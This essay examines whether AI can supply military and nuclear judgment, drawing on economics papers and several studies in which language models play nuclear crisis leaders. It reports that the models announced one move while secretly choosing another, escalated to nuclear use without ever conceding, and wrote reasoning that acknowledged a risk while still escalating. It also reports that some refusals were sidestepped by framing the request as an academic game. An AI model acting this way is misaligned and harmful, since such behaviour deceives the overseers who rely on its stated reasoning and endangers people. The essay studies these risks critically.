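Goldfarb accepted in the interview that a machine with enough data could in principle learn to predict human judgment, leaving people with higher-level decisions. In call centers, AI has already learned some of the workers' skill. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses a study in which an AI tool helped staff solve 14 percent more customer problems an hour. Novices and low-skilled staff improved by 34 percent and the most experienced hardly at all, because the tool predicted the right reply as well as the best staff did. Knowing how bad each kind of mistake would be mattered less in this job, since that knowledge was less scarce and the stakes were lower. The study is therefore better evidence that machines can learn skill than that they can learn values. Agrawal and colleagues still expect more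 sophisticated AI to change which kinds of judgment are scarce.

The nearest military equivalent would be a program that learns from a commander's past approvals and refusals. Suppose it matches the commander in 970 of 1,000 recorded cases. Whether that is good enough depends on the other 30, which may well be the unusual cases where a considered decision matters most. The records would also include days of poor judgment. By one officer's account, his unit in Gaza lowered its threshold when it was short of targets, and a program trained on those days would learn the lower standard as if it had been carefully considered.

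Goldfarb himself named several limits. There may never be enough data on some kinds of judgment, people's judgment changes, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Changing judgment is a serious problem in war. Israel changed its view of acceptable civilian deaths within days of 7 October, so a program trained on its earlier decisions would have predicted the later ones badly. The third limit gives people no advantage over machines, as Goldfarb agreed when one of the hosts pointed out that humans can't see the alternative outcome either.

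It also isn't clear whose preferences a general model would express. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries as the decision-maker. The models did draw on information about each country. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

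But when asked whether a country such as South Korea, Ukraine or Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, every model recommended against it about 99 percent of the time or more, and the country made no significant difference. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so some governments have decided otherwise. Answers this uniform probably reflect the developers' training, or the dominant views in the text the models learned from, more than any government's preferences. Jensen and colleagues can't say why models differ, because developers don't disclose how they train them.

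Goldfarb tells companies that when they choose an AI vendor, they delegate to it part of their understanding of what matters. A defense ministry that buys a general model also buys some of its developer's judgments. Anthropic stated its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons openly, so the Pentagon could object to them, but a ministry might not notice a tendency that appears only in the model's answers.

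### Reasoning without many examples

The first stage of training a general model takes huge amounts of text, but Goldfarb describes that data as essentially interchangeable. An army can therefore use a model to discuss a blockade without first collecting thousands of labeled examples of blockades. It is harder to tell whether the model's forecasts are any good in a situation for which it has no close examples.

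*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence. Kenneth Payne, a professor of defense studies at King's College London, had three commercial models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in an invented crisis. Every turn, each model wrote an assessment and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. Payne scored the 30 possible moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only verbal descriptions of them.

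In games without a deadline, forecasts were off by an average of 85 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 149 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the escalation ladder, 325 points separate the first nuclear posturing from the first use of a nuclear weapon, so the typical forecast was close enough to be useful. The models worked only from the briefing, the opponent's earlier moves and their general knowledge.

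The forecasts failed when the opponent's situation changed. GPT-5.2 played cautiously in open-ended games and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 won by threatening a strategic nuclear strike. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, yet it forecast one more threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated much further.

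Goldfarb's hosts raised the same difficulty with a simpler example. A program that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain will wrongly infer rain when it sees protesters in Hong Kong, who carried umbrellas as a symbol. One host replied that a current model could check the weather forecast and the news. The other asked what would happen if a new government had taken control of the forecast. War is closer to the second case because an enemy will try to corrupt whatever the model checks. Goldfarb called the umbrella mistake a failure of prediction, so his theory gives no reason to think that people will always be better at avoiding it.

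Forecasting tournaments, in which people and programs put probabilities on events that haven't happened yet, test this ability more fairly, because nobody can have read the answers. But a good average score wouldn't show that a program could supply the judgment an army needs. A program that forecast "no invasion" every month might be right for ten years and then miss the invasion. An army would need to know how well the program forecast surprises, and there are few of those to score.

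### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models into wargames to test sense-making and decision-making together. Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, five models each directed eight imaginary countries, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated during a game. The escalation followed no predictable pattern, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

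*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's decision. The models also couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background or personal preferences. A program with that weakness would predict the decisions of an average officer rather than those of the commander it was supposed to serve.

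Payne's 2026 study used newer models and longer games, with 21 games and 329 turns in all. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates GPT-5.2's role in all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen very high levels of escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, but in Payne's paper that figure is the share of games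 in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and posturing.

No model ever used any of the ladder's eight conciliatory moves, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

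The game's rules may explain part of this behavior. Every contest produced a winner, so a model that conceded lost the game. If only winning counted, a desperate gamble made sense when the deadline would make a loss final. Some of the behavior came from the instructions, since Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. All the players were models, so the study can't show what human experts would have done with the same briefing.

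GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. In Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 and the other models each chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of their answers on escalation. The many chances to escalate in a game explain only part of this gap, since a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest may come from facing an opponent who escalates, or from having something to lose.

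The inconsistency of the answers would be a more immediate problem for a staff officer. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option, meaning a threat or actual use, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this on 42 percent. Consistency doesn't make advice good, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

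Models also recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. That may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. A difference caused by the language of the prompt is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the final decision in an invented conflict where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch would win without retaliation, and varied only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Perhaps the language changes whose attitudes a model reproduces.

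Several models in that study also refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. An army couldn't count on such refusals as a safeguard.

These studies expose models' weaknesses better than they measure how far models fall short of people. Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison with experts, using models from 2024. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as human players in four crises, but the humans were business students. Jensen and colleagues decided against a human baseline because experts disagree so much that it would have required answers from a wide range of people. If experts disagree that much, a model that differs from one of them hasn't necessarily judged badly.

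Payne's games also show a risk in relying on a model's written reasoning. In one game, Claude wrote in its assessment that it might be underrating the risks of further escalation, but on the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic strike. An officer who read only the assessment might conclude that the model had taken the risk into account.

### The economists' new models

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues revise their original theory by dividing judgment into two abilities. Opportunity judgment is noticing that a piece of work could be better. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do once you know the situation, which is close to the judgment in their earlier model.

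The model describes someone who improves a piece of work step by step until they can't think of another improvement. If the chance of noticing the next improvement is γ and each improvement is worth M after the cost of making it, the whole process is worth γM / (1 − γ). Suppose an AI tool raises M from 2 to 3 for officers drafting a plan. For an officer who notices the next improvement half the time, the value of the process rises from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. For an officer who notices it 80 percent of the time, the value rises from 8 to 12, a gain of 4. In this model, the tool always complements opportunity judgment, which is the ability to notice improvements.

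AI tools may not be worth more to people with better payoff judgment, because people put in less effort when a tool does part of the work. Suppose two analysts each identify a situation correctly 80 percent of the time without the tool. A correct identification is worth 10 to the analyst who always knows what to do with it and 5 to the one who knows what to do half the time. If the tool raises accuracy to 90 percent, the better judge gains 1 and the other gains 0.5. But if both relax so much that accuracy falls to 70 percent, the better judge loses 1 and the other loses 0.5. Both may still use the tool because it saves effort, but it is worth less to the better judge than to the other analyst.

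The model also covers full automation, which has to rely on judgment that people fix in advance. Suppose a person notices the next improvement 80 percent of the time and a machine is 90 percent as good, so it notices 72 percent. A single miss ends the process, so the person makes four improvements on average and the machine about 2.6, or 64 percent as many. The machine would have to make up the difference by costing less or carrying out the improvements better. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that improving the tools can make full automation less attractive, because the tools also make the person more productive.

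This would support Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, but it requires the machine's judgment to lag while its other abilities improve. General AI may improve both at once. If the machine noticed improvements as often as the person did, the penalty would disappear. The model assumes human judgment is the upper limit, so it doesn't allow for a machine that notices more.

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reaches a much worse result for most workers. In its model, questions lie at different distances from what people already know. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, so their answers lose value steadily with distance, and past some point they do better not to answer. "Geniuses" work out each answer afresh, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. AI also works out each answer afresh, perhaps less efficiently than the geniuses, but its supply is unlimited.

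At distance *d*, a routine answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *q* is the distance beyond which routine workers can't help. A human genius's answer is worth 1 − η*d*² and an AI's 1 − η′*d*², where η and η′ measure how quickly the value falls with distance. The table uses invented values of 0.25 for *q*, 2 for η and 4 for η′.

| Distance from what people know | Routine worker | AI | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
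| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At first, organizations keep routine workers in their old jobs, and human geniuses move to the hardest questions, where their lead over AI is largest. Later, organizations reassign everyone, and AI takes over all the routine work. According to the paper's summary, this may happen if AI comes close to a human genius in efficiency, but the formula sets a looser condition. Routine workers lose all their work whenever η′ is no greater than 1/*q*². Here that limit is 16, so AI would replace all of them even if its costs rose eight times as fast as a human genius's.

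Staff officers who apply doctrine to familiar problems resemble the routine workers, and an army has far more of them than it has brilliant commanders. But the model leaves out most of what makes war difficult. It has no enemy, and the value of an answer depends only on its accuracy, so nobody has to decide what is worth doing. A manager decides which questions go to whom, but the model doesn't cover whether AI could do that job. Agrawal and colleagues also note that treating AI as an independent worker may miss its most promising uses. The paper suggests that an army could do without many of the people it now relies on for skills other than judgment, but it doesn't show that machines can judge in the narrow sense.

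### Machines that cannot judge, and machines that should not

The economic argument depends on the claim that machines cannot judge, which is about ability and which evidence can refute. The usual reasons for keeping people in charge mostly support a different claim, that machines should not be allowed to judge. That claim is about authority, and it could be right even if a machine decided better than any general.

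One reason is that people have to set the aims. Goldfarb argues that if machines exist to serve people, they will always need people to tell them what people want. He adds that people leave much of a goal unstated, and he doesn't know whether a machine could work out the rest. This is a good reply to the idea that people will have no role, but a president and a few advisers could set the aims for an entire army. Goldfarb also accepts that AI could give a small number of model builders extraordinary power by spreading their judgment widely. An army that needs judgment from only a few dozen people would depend on them heavily, but it would not be the complex organization, with a high demand for skilled people, that he and Lindsay predicted.

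Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Goldfarb asks whether people should behave differently when a model is right 99.99 percent of the time than when it is right 99.9999 percent. Over 13,000 strikes, the number in the Iran campaign, the first rate means about one mistake and the second almost certainly none. Even if people working without AI would have made far more mistakes, someone has to decide whether hitting one wrong building is acceptable. But a person can be responsible for a decision they barely thought about, like the officers who spent 20 seconds on each target.

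Allies and enemies also have to believe what a government says. An ally may not trust a promise that rests on a program whose advice changes from one run to the next. But experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, the need to be believed could push a government towards automating the most dangerous decisions.

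A more practical objection is that an army can't delegate to a system that exceeds its orders, however well it reasons. Software that handled 5,000 targets a day and exceeded its authority once in 1,000 cases would do so five times a day. But developers may solve this engineering problem, so it is weak support for a permanent human role.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment doesn't depend on what machines can do, so it is more durable than a claim about their limits. But Jensen and colleagues point out that language models can still shape the assessments and options that reach the person deciding. A rule that a person must approve each decision also creates demand for approvals, but an army can meet that demand without employing people with good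 judgment or giving them time to use it.

### If judgment stops being scarce

If AI supplied the judgment and needed little new data, an army would no longer have to spend years training officers and cleaning up records before a new system helped it, so its rivals would have less time to respond. The advantage would also be easier to copy than one that depended on experienced officers, because a government that bought or stole the model would get its judgment too. Governments would then compete harder for whatever was still scarce, probably chips, computing power and missiles.

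A government might fear a short lead more than a long one, because a side whose advantage lasts only six months before a rival copies it may feel pressure to use it in that time.

Giving both sides the same AI adviser wouldn't necessarily make a crisis safer. Payne had three models each play against a copy of itself, and none of the crises stayed conventional. The two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did so on the sixth but played on for 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, so the differences between models may not hold up.

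A government could still choose to keep people in charge and accept slower decisions. It would then want its rivals to do the same. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it very hard to tell an officer who studies each target from one who approves it in 20 seconds.
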